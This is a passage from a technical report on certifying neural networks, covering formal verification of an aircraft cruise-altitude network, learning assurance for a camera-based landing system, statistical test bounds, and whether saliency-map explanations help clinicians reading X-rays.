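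The drawback is the number of cells. Each is 0.02 wide, so one input needs 50 cells, two need 2,500, and five need 50^5, or 312.5 million. This assumes that the limit of 2 still holds when all five inputs change together. Every cell needs a reference answer for its centre, computed by the slow algorithm that the network is meant to replace. At a tenth of a second per answer, one processor would take about a year.

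Collins therefore divides the space in stages, making smaller cells only where the proof fails. Suppose engineers start with ten divisions per input, which gives 100,000 cells with a half-width of 0.05. Wherever *E* changes by no more than 0.4 per unit, the limit is 0.03 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.05, and the large cell passes. If 1% of the cells fail and engineers split each into 5^5 = 3,125 smaller ones, the total is about 3.2 million. The slow algorithm could then supply the answers in less than four days.

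For each cell, a solver calculates a range that contains every answer the network can give there, much as the verifiers for ACAS Xu do. Engineers also need to know how much the reference can change within the cell, and the altitude it recommends may jump. If 33,000 and 37,000 feet are almost equally efficient, a small change in the aircraft's weight can switch the best choice from one to the other. A cell containing the jump will fail, however small the cell is. Engineers could instead limit the extra fuel burned by following the network's advice, because near the jump both altitudes need about the same amount.

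Clavière reports that the method worked on an avionics function. The published summary of his talk does not name the function, so it may not have been RCL.

Splitting cells selectively does not make the method practical for pictures. Even a greyscale image of 10 by 10 pixels has 100 inputs and would need 50^100 cells, or about 10^170. In *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks*, Yang and Rinard (2019) instead divide up the states of the world that produce the pictures. If a picture depends only on a camera's position and angle, they have just a few quantities to divide. *NNLander-VeriF* (2022) similarly divides up the position of a landing aircraft instead of the pixels its camera records. The proof then depends on a model of how the scene becomes a picture, so it does not apply in rain if the model leaves rain out.

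### What proofs can contribute without a reference

Many networks have no reference function, so engineers have to prove narrower properties. In a joint project called ForMuLA, which ended in April 2023, Collins and the European regulator, EASA, studied what such proofs could contribute. According to EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, formal methods can help to assess a network's stability, its robustness and whether it behaves as intended. EASA uses "stability" to mean that small disturbances in the input, such as sensor noise, have little effect on the output, whereas the concern with the F-15 was the stability of a feedback loop.

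These topics correspond to objectives that EASA set out in its 2024 guidance, which also anticipates a use for formal methods after training:

| Objective | What the developer has to verify | Possible use of formal methods |
|---|---|---|
| LM-10 | The trained network meets its requirements | Prove that inputs in a given range always produce outputs in an expected range |
| LM-12 | Input noise has little effect anywhere in the operational design domain | Prove a limit on the change in output around given inputs |
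| LM-13 | The network is robust in adverse conditions | Search for small input changes that cause wrong answers |
| IMP-06 | Converting the network for the aircraft's computer has not harmed its properties | Prove that the converted network keeps them |

The last of these matters for RCL-like networks too. If engineers have proved an error limit of 0.05 for the trained network, and the output of the converted version on the aircraft never differs from the trained network's by more than 0.001, the converted version's error limit is 0.051.

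ForMuLA's example was a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings, for use by maintenance staff on the ground. Nobody knows the true remaining life for every possible set of sensor readings, so the team could not check every estimate against a correct answer. Instead, it checked properties that a sensible estimate should have. One was monotonicity, which requires, for example, that the estimate not rise when the readings indicate more wear.

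Collins also contributed these networks to the annual verification competition, and the 2026 winner solved every problem about them. But the networks are fairly small, and EASA concluded from ForMuLA that the tools needed further development to handle larger ones. Most of the properties are also local. Ladner and colleagues explain that the robustness and monotonicity properties apply only around chosen points, with shifts of 5% to 20% for monotonicity. But EASA's stability objective covers the whole operational design domain, and in its 2024 guidance EASA called formal methods promising for robustness but apparently limited to local evaluations. Collins's division into cells overcomes that limit, but only for networks with few inputs.

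Formal methods also cannot show that the developers collected the right data. ForMuLA used statistical methods to assess data quality.

### An unusually easy case

RCL had three advantages that few other proposed uses share:

| Use of a network | A few numerical inputs | A known right answer for every input | A person with time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended cruise level | Yes | Yes | Yes |
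| Collision avoidance with ACAS Xu | Yes | Only at the table's entries | No, or only seconds |
| Remaining life of a bearing | No | No | Yes |
| Control of a damaged F-15 | Yes | No | No |
| Landing by camera | No | No | Not always |

Without a reference, mistakes are harder to find even when the inputs are simple. Cofer describes an analysis of a Boeing collision-avoidance network that had learned by trial and error instead of copying a table. A verifier confirmed that the aircraft always turned away from a dangerously close intruder flying in the same direction, but found that it did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. The engineers found this mistake because they had thought to check that situation. With a reference for every input, they could have looked for mistakes in every situation.

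But a reference also makes the network less necessary. Cofer acknowledges that the simplest functions on his list have conventional alternatives, and that for these a network only saves memory or computing time. Networks have their greatest advantage in perception, such as recognising a runway, where nobody can write the right answer as a formula, and Cofer considers those networks the hardest to verify.

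The pilot's role does not carry over easily to other uses either. A pilot would probably not notice a recommendation that was 1,000 feet too low, because it would look reasonable. That is acceptable for RCL, where the error wastes some fuel. For a network that warns of traffic, "the pilot decides" would be a much weaker argument, because the pilot might have no way to recognise a missing warning.

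Supporters of the project reply that regulators learn by starting small. Wes Ryan, who worked on certification at the FAA for 20 years, told the panel covered by Evans that the agency wants industry to "help teach the regulator". He added that fly-by-wire controls and satellite navigation also faced uncertainty until someone certified the first version. This is a good reason to have done the project, because FAA staff had to decide, for a real product, what counts as an adequate description of training data and of an operational design domain. Any mistake was unlikely to hurt anyone, and they can apply what they learned to larger projects.

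They learned less about how to show that training has not produced unwanted behaviour, which is the problem that matters most at stricter levels. Ford told the same panel that he saw no need to "reinvent assurance", because engineers verify each feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety. The FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning says, by contrast, that traditional design assurance is not enough for such systems. Ford's position is reasonable at level D, where traditional assurance already consists mostly of testing behaviour. At level C and above, developers must also provide structural coverage, and RCL did not require the FAA to accept a substitute for that coverage.

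In 2023 Cofer proposed two separate starting points for certification: networks whose failure does little harm, and networks simple enough to analyse thoroughly. He thought developers could justify the second kind even at level A, with formal proofs, mathematical reasoning or extremely dense testing. RCL belongs to both groups, so Collins could get it approved without relying on a formal proof. If a company sought approval for a similar network at the stricter level C, the regulator would have to decide whether an error limit proved in every cell can replace coverage.

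Research on the strictest level has begun. The FAA's *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026), a report by GE Aerospace, examines how to argue that a network is safe enough to help align an aircraft with a runway.

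## Landing and traffic detection by camera: assuring networks that see

Collins could check its cruise-altitude network against a slower algorithm, but no such reference exists for finding a runway in a photograph. People have to mark the right answer on each picture by hand, and developers must then argue that results from a limited set of marked pictures will hold for every picture the camera will ever take.

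In 2019 EASA began working on that argument with Daedalean, a Zurich start-up building camera-based instruments for aircraft. Their first joint study, which EASA published in 2020, used a landing system as its example. The second, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), was finished in 2021 and later reissued, and used a system that spots other aircraft. Both studies are mainly about method. The measurements come from a third project, in which Daedalean applied the method to its landing system and flew it with FAA staff on board. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes the results. It is the manufacturer's own account of its product, but it covers the failures in some detail.

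### How the landing system works

A camera under the wing takes six pictures a second. One neural network detects runways in each picture, and a conventional tracking program links the detections from frame to frame, which removes brief false detections and bridges short gaps. The system cuts out a small square around the chosen runway, and a second network estimates six numbers that describe the runway's outline, such as the angle between its left and right edges. The system then uses ordinary geometry to calculate the aircraft's position from these numbers. This step also needs the runway's true width from a database, because a narrow runway nearby can look the same as a wide one far away. Finally, a filter smooths the result based on how an aircraft normally moves.

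This design gives the pilot a useful explanation without anyone having to interpret the weights, because the display draws the estimated runway outline on the camera picture. If the outline fits the runway and the database is correct, the calculated position is right too, however the network arrived at it.

Balduzzi and colleagues class unnoticed wrong guidance as a major failure if the system only advises a pilot in good daylight, which leads to design assurance level C. If the system guides an aircraft with no pilot, the same error is catastrophic and leads to level A.

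### The W-shaped process

*Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) summarises EASA's idea of learning assurance as everything developers do to gain enough confidence that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process. Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, which runs down from requirements to code and back up through testing. EASA and Daedalean added a second V for neural networks, making a W, because developers verify a network once after training and again after converting it for the aircraft's computer.

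The process starts with requirements, including the operational design domain. The landing system was meant to work between 0.3 and 2 nautical miles from a hard runway, on a descent of 2.5 to 8 degrees, with at least 4 km of visibility and the sun at least 5 degrees above the horizon. The network also needs limits that a pilot would not think of, such as a minimum sharpness and a brightness range for the image. EASA therefore separates the operational domain of the whole system from the more detailed operational design domain of the part that contains the network. Werner and colleagues point out that carmakers use "operational design domain" for the whole vehicle.

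The developers then have to collect pictures that cover every part of the domain, in roughly the proportions the aircraft will meet, and label them accurately. Daedalean used more than 200,000 real pictures from 14 airports, plus 30,000 synthetic ones. A trained person took about 20 seconds to label each real picture, which came to more than 1,100 hours in all. When Balduzzi and colleagues divided the possible positions of the aircraft into 1,000 boxes, only about 700 contained any pictures. Most of the empty boxes were positions where flying would be dangerous. They concluded that the data were not complete enough, and wanted more pictures of bad weather, deserts and very wide runways.

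Before training, the developers decide how to measure errors, what result they need and which network designs to try. Fixing the target in advance prevents them from lowering it to match what the network achieves. They then train several versions and compare them on validation data.

Next, the developers verify the chosen network on the test set, which a separate team should ideally build from the requirements. They also look for patterns in the errors, since a mistake that recurs on one kind of runway is more dangerous than the same number of scattered mistakes. Daedalean used validation data instead of a test set because its system was still in development and a suitable test set would have cost too much. The project therefore tried the process without its most important evidence.

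The second half of the W begins with conversion to flight hardware. To make the network faster, developers often store the weights less precisely and remove some calculations. If weights between −1 and 1 are stored in 8 bits, the available values are about 0.008 apart. Rounding then changes each weight by up to 0.004, and millions of such changes can add up to a different answer. The hardware is also a problem. In January 2024 EASA announced the release of an appendix on whether graphics processors, the usual chips for neural networks, could comply with its guidance on aircraft electronics. Confidentiality had kept the appendix out of the first edition.

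Developers then repeat the verification on the converted network and check its speed and memory use. Independent reviewers confirm that nobody trained the network on the test pictures and that the data still match the requirements. Finally, engineers test the complete system using conventional methods.

This process restores part of the traceability that neural networks lack. A reviewer can trace the requirement to work at 2 nautical miles to the pictures and test results that support it, but not to the weights that implement it. Assurance therefore depends on how much the test results can prove.

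### Two flights in Florida

On 31 March 2021 a Cessna 182 flew eighteen approaches over two flights, and only some of the runways had appeared in the training data. On the first approach, to a runway from the training data, guidance began 1.9 nautical miles out and stayed within about 0.3 degrees of the GPS track for most of the descent. An error of 0.3 degrees is about 24 metres of height at that distance and 8 metres at the point where guidance was due to end. The GPS position was uncertain by about 10 metres, so the flights could not measure the system's accuracy very closely.

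Several things went wrong:

- When the pilot turned sharply, the system lost the runway for a few seconds. The prototype's computer was so slow that it searched for runways only once every 1.4 seconds.
- On two of the four approaches to an unfamiliar runway, a parallel runway came into view first. The system could not settle on the right one, recognised that its estimates were very uncertain and gave no guidance.
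- Between airports, the system briefly tracked a river with two bridges as if it were a runway.
- On one approach, the system underestimated both distance and height because the database had the wrong runway width. If a 32-metre runway is listed as 30 metres wide, everything seems about 6% closer than it is. The outline on the display would still fit perfectly.
- In the evening, FAA pilots could see a runway that the system did not detect. The last landing took place in light well below the system's limits.

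Balduzzi and colleagues judge that the system performed well and that they understood its failures. This judgment seems fair for a prototype, and the second flight included good guidance on a runway the network had never seen. But by the 3/*n* rule, even eighteen perfect approaches would only have shown that the failure rate was below about one in six.

### Familiar and unfamiliar runways

The validation data show more clearly how well the network generalises. Balduzzi and colleagues published these errors for a snapshot of the second network taken partway through training. The vanishing point is where the runway's edges would meet in the picture if extended. The 95th percentile is the error that only one picture in 20 exceeds.

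| Pictures | Vertical error in vanishing point: median / 95th percentile (pixels) | Error in angle between edges: median / 95th percentile (degrees) |
|---|---|---|
| Random frames from the training approaches | 1.6 / 16.8 | 0.4 / 1.8 |
| New approaches at Buochs, Switzerland | 1.0 / 15.9 | 0.5 / 2.0 |
| New approaches in Florida | 1.3 / 6.4 | 0.4 / 1.1 |
| New approaches at Brno, Czech Republic | 6.2 / 52.8 | 0.9 / 1.9 |
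| Runways absent from training | 16.8 / 292.4 | 1.7 / 6.6 |

On runways absent from training, the typical error in the vanishing point was about ten times as large as on the random frames. Some of the random frames came from a fraction of a second before or after a training picture, so they tested little more than whether the network remembered its training data. Further training may have reduced the difference in error, but a developer who had tested only on random frames would not have known about it.

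### What a test score guarantees

Suppose the developers have finished a network and test it on *n* pictures drawn independently from the conditions in which it will work. The chance that the measured error rate falls short of the true one by ε or more is at most e^(−2*n*ε²). Setting this chance equal to *d* and solving for ε gives a generalisation bound:

true error ≤ measured error + √(ln(1/*d*) / (2*n*)), with confidence 1 − *d*.

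If the network misses the runway in 2% of 10,000 test pictures, then with 95% confidence it misses it in at most about 3.2% of all pictures, a margin of 1.2 percentage points. Reducing that margin to a tenth takes a hundred times as many pictures, or a million. Balduzzi and colleagues estimate that a million pictures would require 46 hours of flying with a runway in view, and that 20 people would then need about six weeks to label them.

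They calculated similar bounds for the average size and spread of the landing network's errors, but only as an illustration. They assumed a million test pictures with the same results as their much smaller validation set. They also left out one runway because the network's errors there were biased in one direction. This simplified the later calculations, but a safety assessment needs to include runways on which the network is consistently wrong.

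A guarantee based on the training pictures alone would save all this work. The formula above does not provide one, because it assumes that the network was fixed before anyone drew the pictures, whereas training chooses the weights to fit them. To allow for that choice, the bound has to hold for all *K* networks that training could have produced. The chance that at least one of them looks too good by ε is at most *K* times as large as before, and the margin becomes

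√((ln *K* + ln(1/*d*)) / (2*n*)).

The margin grows only a little when the list of candidates is short. Choosing the best of 100 finished networks on the same 10,000 pictures raises it from 1.2 to about 1.9 points. But each network that estimates the runway's outline has about 2.25 million adjustable numbers. If each number is stored in 32 bits, *K* is 2^72,000,000. With 200,000 training pictures, the margin is then about 1,100 percentage points, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 100%. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 250 billion pictures, or some 1,300 years of filming at six frames a second.

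Trained networks can often be compressed, which makes the effective number of possibilities much smaller, and researchers have used this to find tighter bounds. The bounds are still weak: Balduzzi and colleagues cite one that guaranteed an image classifier just above 5% accuracy when its measured accuracy was 65%. They recommend basing the guarantee on test data and using such bounds only to warn of overfitting.

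Some bounds are misleading even as a warning. In 2024 the MLEAP consortium, which Airbus Protect and two partners formed to study these problems for EASA, reported that certain bounds based on the size of the weights correlate negatively with generalisation. A developer who chose the network with the better bound could therefore end up with the one that generalises worse.

The consortium had less success checking the assumption behind every test-based bound, that the pictures represent real use. It identified more than fifteen factors that affect whether data are complete and representative, and tried existing methods on collision avoidance, aircraft inspection and the transcription of air traffic control speech. None of the methods could isolate even a few of these factors, and experts always had to interpret the results. But the consortium found the methods helpful in combination. It recommends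 using the operational design domain to decide what data to collect, and then using the trained network's mistakes to find what is missing.

The MLEAP consortium distinguishes robustness to changes in pixels, objects, whole scenes and sequences of events. The distinction matters for cameras because a proof that a network tolerates small changes to pixels does not show that it can handle a different scene, such as a river with two bridges.

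### Why successive frames are not separate tests

The bounds also require independent pictures, but a camera that takes six a second produces long runs of nearly identical ones. Suppose a network has ten frames in which to detect another aircraft and misses it in 5% of frames. If the misses are independent, the network misses the aircraft in all ten frames with probability 0.05^10, or about once in 10 trillion encounters. But if glare from a low sun blinds the camera for the whole of 1% of encounters, the system fails in at least 1% of encounters, about 100 billion times as often.

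A test on shuffled single frames cannot distinguish these cases. If the network misses every frame in 1% of encounters and about 4% of frames in the rest, it still misses 5% overall. Developers have to test on whole encounters and count each encounter once.

Balduzzi and colleagues measured how long the landing system's errors persist. On average across the landing approaches used for training, frames had to be about three seconds apart before their errors were effectively unrelated. At six frames a second, only about one frame in 18 adds new information. A set of 10,000 successive frames is therefore worth about 560 independent ones, which widens the margin at 95% confidence from 1.2 to about 5.2 percentage points.

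Even that is too optimistic for unfamiliar runways, because all pictures of the same airport show the same surroundings and markings. If each of the 14 airports counted as one independent trial, the margin would be about 33 points. Adding airports improves the estimate for a new airport much more than adding frames does.

The same problem affects calculations about the tracking program. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that the first network misses a visible runway in 10% of frames, independently, and calculate the probability that the program loses the runway at least once in five minutes. The probability is 1.6% if the program gives up after five consecutive misses and about 1 in 6 million if it waits for ten. But ten frames last only 1.7 seconds. If misses persist for about three seconds, as the second network's errors did, waiting for ten frames will help far less than the calculation suggests.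 Balduzzi and colleagues call independence a simplification and say that a complete assessment would have to include correlation between misses.

When the runway is hidden in every frame, a second source of information can solve the problem if it fails for different reasons than the camera. Satellite navigation is one example, because glare does not affect it and the jamming that disrupts it does not affect a camera. A better filter cannot solve the problem, since averaging frames does not recover a runway that appears in none of them.

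### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

Test results do not apply to pictures from outside the operational design domain, so the system needs a way to recognise such pictures. Conventional code can do some simple checks, such as measuring brightness and sharpness, or using a rough position from another instrument to check that the aircraft is within the permitted area.

For less obvious cases, Daedalean trained four copies of the second network from different random starting weights. On familiar pictures the copies should give similar answers, while on strange ones they may disagree. The monitor combines their disagreement with the uncertainty that each copy reports, and rejects a picture if the total exceeds a threshold. Balduzzi and colleagues tested it on validation pictures of runways and on pictures without a runway that the first network had wrongly passed on. They give two measures for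 each threshold, and the way these change with the threshold fits only the following reading:

| Threshold | Runway pictures accepted | Share of accepted pictures that had no runway |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 95.3% | 0.9% |
| Chosen | 96.4% | 1.4% |
| Lenient | 99.1% | 12.4% |

The monitor clearly helps, but the last column depends on how many pictures without a runway the test included, so it does not give an error rate for real flights. The runways the monitor wrongly rejected were very far away, very close or hard to see, which is when a pilot might most want help. The monitor was unfinished at the time of the Florida flights, so Daedalean had switched it off before the system mistook the river for a runway.

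A real runway in unfamiliar surroundings is probably harder to recognise as strange than a picture with no runway. The monitor can react only if the networks report their uncertainty accurately, and the snapshot from training gives reason to doubt that they do. If a network's uncertainty estimates are accurate, about 68% of its errors should fall within the range it reports. For the vertical position of the vanishing point, 73% did so on random frames from the training approaches, but only 23% did on runways absent from training. The network was therefore much too confident on the unfamiliar runways, where its errors were largest. Copies trained on the same pictures can also share a blind spot and give the same wrong answer.

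### Arguing from properties instead of process

In 2022 the Royal Aeronautical Society's *Pushing the Envelope* reported that Daedalean expected owners of small aircraft to adopt its technology within a few years, on hardware from the avionics maker Avidyne. But according to AIN's *Situational Intelligence Certifiable AI Empowering Pilots* (2025), regulators had still not certified any AI-based safety-critical system for civil aviation. In February 2026 Werner and colleagues wrote that no certification process for such systems existed. The joint studies had more effect on regulation, since EASA used both in drafting its first guidance on machine learning.

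The W-shaped process asks whether developers have carried out the right activities. The FAA and NASA have also considered a different basis for approval, in which the developers argue directly that the product has three "overarching properties":

- **Intent**: the behaviour that the engineers have specified is the behaviour that people want from the system.
- **Correctness**: the product behaves as specified under foreseeable operating conditions.
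- **Innocuity**: anything in the product that the specification does not call for has no unacceptable effect.

Innocuity addresses the same concern as structural coverage does in conventional software. If innocuity could be established for a network, it might fill the gap that RCL avoided by staying at level D.

A GE study for the FAA, published in July 2026, applies this approach to a hypothetical level A system that steers an aircraft towards the centre of the runway after touchdown. Each of three cameras feeds a network with its own filter for unfamiliar inputs, and a flight management computer combines the three outputs. The example network is tiny. It receives each picture as 128 grey squares, and its developers trained it on about 179,000 pictures of a single runway in a flight simulator. Its combined squared error in position and heading was between 2.7 and 3.7 in daytime but 15.7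 at night.

The GE researchers make a separate argument for each property, and the premises of each argument need their own evidence. The argument for correctness, for instance, requires that the data used to qualify the network be separate from the data used to develop it. Innocuity was the hardest to argue because networks lack traceability. The researchers therefore ask engineers to list every way the network could contribute to an accident and to show that a requirement deals with each one. The requirement may apply to the network or to equipment that uses its output. In the example, the flight management computer must announce a failure if the three networks disagree for ten consecutive cycles.

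This has an advantage over a list of activities because it makes engineers trace a network's mistakes to their effect on the aircraft. The example also shows two weaknesses. First, a failure is announced only when the networks disagree, but networks trained on similar pictures could all make the same mistake at night. Second, the aircraft still needs guidance after a failure is announced. GE's hazard assessment classes the loss of all three answers as catastrophic, just like a wrong answer, so rejecting doubtful pictures is safe only if something else can take over.

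The argument for innocuity also needs a complete list of failures, and the researchers accept that completeness is hard to prove for real-world systems. Kurd and Kelly raised the same difficulty in 2003. The approach does not prescribe how to support its premises, so a company using it for a landing camera would still need test pictures, bounds and monitors, and would have to agree with the regulator on how many independent approaches are enough for level A.

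## Diagnostic imaging: do explanations of network outputs help?

Daedalean's landing display let a pilot check the network's answer by seeing whether the outline fitted the runway. A doctor has no such check on a network that reads a chest X-ray and outputs a probability of disease. Developers therefore often add an explanation, usually a coloured map of the parts of the picture that influenced the output. The doctor has a reason to believe the answer if the map highlights diseased tissue, and a reason to ignore it if the map highlights the edge of the picture. Researchers have tested whether this works by showing such explanations to hundreds of clinicians and measuring their diagnoses.

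### X-ray networks that took a shortcut

In 2020 several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, questioned what those networks had learned. The groups had taken X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one source and X-rays of other people from another. Any consistent difference between the sources, such as the style of the lettering, therefore separated the COVID-19 X-rays from the rest perfectly, and a network could lower its training loss by using it. Researchers call this shortcut learning. The valve network that learned pump vibration instead of pressure would be another example.

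DeGrave and colleagues trained networks in the same way. Their 408 COVID-19 images came from a public collection assembled from scientific papers and websites, while their 112,120 images without COVID-19 came from a single American hospital. They also built a second dataset in which both kinds of image came from the same region of Spain. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen COVID-19 image a higher score than a randomly chosen image without COVID-19. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect network has an AUC of 1.

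DeGrave and colleagues measured AUCs of 0.995 and 0.992 when they tested each network on new images from the dataset it was trained on, but only 0.70 and 0.76 on images from the other dataset. The networks had lost 60% and 47% of their advantage over guessing, and testing only on new images from the training dataset would not have revealed this. Simpler networks did no better. The drop also remained when the team counted an image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease in it.

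To find the shortcuts, the team first computed saliency maps, which colour each pixel by its influence on the output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, as well as arrows, image edges and the diaphragm. The team then trained another kind of network to turn COVID-19-negative X-rays into plausible positive ones, and the reverse. This network altered the lungs, but also the side markers and the borders.

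Finally, they edited the images. Putting the side marker from a COVID-19 image into an image of a patient without the disease raised the network's estimated probability of COVID-19 from about one in a million to about one half. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the picture multiplied the estimated odds by more than 600. Fewer than 1% of 1,000 randomly chosen patches of the same size had as large an effect.

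Testing on other hospitals' images exposed the problem, the maps suggested a cause, and the edits confirmed it. DeGrave and colleagues add that such testing can miss some shortcuts. Their networks could learn to recognise a patient's sex in both datasets. If more men than women had COVID-19 at every hospital, a network that recognised men would seem useful at all of them.

### How a program computes a saliency map

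The simplest saliency map gives the gradient ∂*S*/∂*x*ᵢ for each pixel *x*ᵢ, which is how fast the score *S* for a diagnosis changes as that pixel gets brighter. Training uses the same kind of calculation to find how the loss changes with each weight, but for a saliency map the weights stay fixed.

Suppose a picture has only two pixels, one in the lung with brightness *l* and one in the side marker with brightness *m*, and a small network computes

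*S* = 2*l* + 1 − max(0, 1 − 4*m*).

If *l* is 0.3 and *m* is 0.8, the score is 1.6. Slightly brightening the lung pixel raises the score at a rate of 2. Brightening the marker changes nothing, because the last term is already zero. The saliency map is therefore (2, 0) and highlights only the lung. But erasing the marker would cut the score from 1.6 to 0.6. The map misses this effect because the gradient measures only how the score responds to tiny changes.

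Integrated gradients is a method designed for this problem. It starts from a baseline, such as an all-black picture, and averages each pixel's gradient along the way from the baseline to the real picture. It then multiplies that average by the pixel's total change in brightness. The marker's gradient is 4 until its brightness reaches 0.25 and zero from there to 0.8, so the average is 1.25 and the marker's share is 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. The lung's share is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. The shares add up to 1.6, the difference between this picture's score and the black picture's. DeGrave and colleagues used a version that averages over many baseline X-rays.

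### Does the map depend on the network?

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a test of such methods. They replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, one layer after another, starting nearest the output, and recomputed the saliency map after each step. A network with random weights recognises nothing, so a map that explained the trained network's answer should change.

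Plain gradients and Grad-CAM, a popular method that produces a coarser map from one of the network's last layers, both passed. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values during the gradient calculation, gave almost the same map however many layers the team had randomised. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without training. With integrated gradients, randomisation scrambled the positive and negative values, but the outline of a bird remained visible. The method multiplies gradients by each pixel's difference from the baseline, so a black background always gets zero and the object stands out whatever the weights are.

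In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels before training. The networks memorised the wrong labels and did no better than guessing on new pictures. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned its shape. A neat outline of a lung could mislead a doctor in the same way.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the result depends on the images used. When the researchers used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed the test. Failing the original test therefore does not make a method useless for every task. But nobody knows what the correct map for an X-ray network looks like, so a developer cannot easily tell whether a method that failed the test would still be useful for that network.

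Comparing saliency maps with radiologists' markings does not settle whether the maps describe the network. In *Solving the 'black box'*, Ridley reports a study in which seven saliency methods all did worse than radiologists at locating ten conditions on chest X-rays. This is a good reason not to use the maps to find disease, but it is weaker evidence about whether they describe the network, because a map that highlights a side marker fails to locate the pneumonia but may still show what the network used.

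### A limit on what attributions can reveal

Integrated gradients and another common method, SHAP, both divide a score among the features of the input. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this can leave the user no better informed than a coin toss. Their theorem covers methods with two properties:

- **Complete**: the shares always add up to the difference between the score and the average score on the baseline.
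- **Linear**: if the model just adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the share it would get alone.

One pixel is enough to show the difficulty. Let the baseline be 0 and the pixel's brightness 0.5, and compare two models:

*A*(*x*) = *x* and *B*(*x*) = min(3*x*, 1 − *x*).

Both models output 0 at the baseline and 0.5 for the actual picture, so a complete method must assign the pixel a share of 0.5 in both. But brightening the pixel raises *A*'s output and lowers *B*'s. Someone who sees only the share cannot tell which model it came from.

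The theorem applies to any question about how the output behaves when a feature changes within some range around its actual value. It has two further conditions. The baseline must include values outside that range, which a black picture normally does. The family of possible models must also be rich enough to show either behaviour inside the range while taking simple shapes made of straight pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition. Then every rule for answering the question from the attribution alone satisfies

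specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Sensitivity here is the rule's chance of detecting a behaviour that is present, and specificity is its chance of correctly reporting that a behaviour is absent. Each is the value for the least favourable model. A coin toss scores 0.5 on both, which already reaches the limit.

The theorem concerns the worst-case model, so explanation methods could work better on a particular trained network. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained networks on eight standard datasets and tested whether the methods could show if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output depended on the feature at all. Integrated gradients and SHAP did about as well as guessing on both questions. Plain gradients sometimes did better on simple tables of data, but on images every method was close to guessing. The image test was harsh because it changed one pixel at a time, whereas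 a doctor looks at whole regions, but the theorem also extends to groups of features.

Attributions are still reliable for linear models, and plain gradients perfectly answer questions about small enough changes. For other questions, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the input many times and running the network on each version. DeGrave and colleagues did much the same when they swapped side markers. They also defended their saliency method as guaranteed to give importance to important pixels and none to unimportant ones, but the theorem shows that this guarantee is much narrower than it sounds. Their case against the COVID-19 networks is convincing mainly because of their edits to the images.

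*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when two features carry nearly the same information, no explanation method can rank every pair of features, be faithful to each network, and give the same ranking after retraining. For example, the side marker and the image border might each identify the hospital, and two equally accurate networks might rely on different ones. If a developer retrains a network, the old explanations may no longer hold.

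### Trials with clinicians

An imperfect explanation could still help if it made doctors more alert to wrong answers. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. According to The Hospitalist, each participant assessed nine written cases of acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see the AI's predictions with image-based explanations and 231 to see the predictions alone.

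With a normal model and explanations, accuracy was 4.4 percentage points higher than without AI. With a deliberately biased model, it was 11.3 points lower, and Patient Safety Learning (2023) reports that explanations did not mitigate the harm. This is strong evidence against using explanations as a safeguard, because the experiment was large and randomised and directly tested what happens when the model is wrong. Its main limitation is that it used written cases, so wrong diagnoses had no consequences for real patients.

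A later experiment suggests why explanations fail in this role. According to RSNA, the radiology society that published it, physicians each read eight chest X-rays with correct or incorrect advice from a simulated AI. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists prefer local AI advice over global* reports that explanations highlighting the important part of the image made the 220 physicians trust the advice more quickly, whether or not it was right.

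To measure the value of an explanation, a trial has to separate its effect from that of the AI's answer. Several recent ones do:

- Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, asked ten ultrasound clinicians to estimate the age of a fetus from 65 images at each of three stages. The explanations showed similar parts of earlier images.
- Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, had 76 dermatologists tell melanomas from harmless moles in 16 images, first with the AI's answers and then with explanations that named and located the features dermatologists look for.
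- Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly divided 101 American radiologists into four groups, who each diagnosed 20 published cases. Three groups had help from the language model GPT-4, in different formats.
- Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, review 51 studies, including one in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans.

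| Trial | Measure | No AI | AI answer only | Answer and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nicolson and colleagues | Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Neurosurgeons | Accuracy | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| Chanda and colleagues | Balanced accuracy | – | 79.9% | 82.7% |
| Spitzer and colleagues | Accuracy compared with no AI | – | +5.0 points | +12.2 points |

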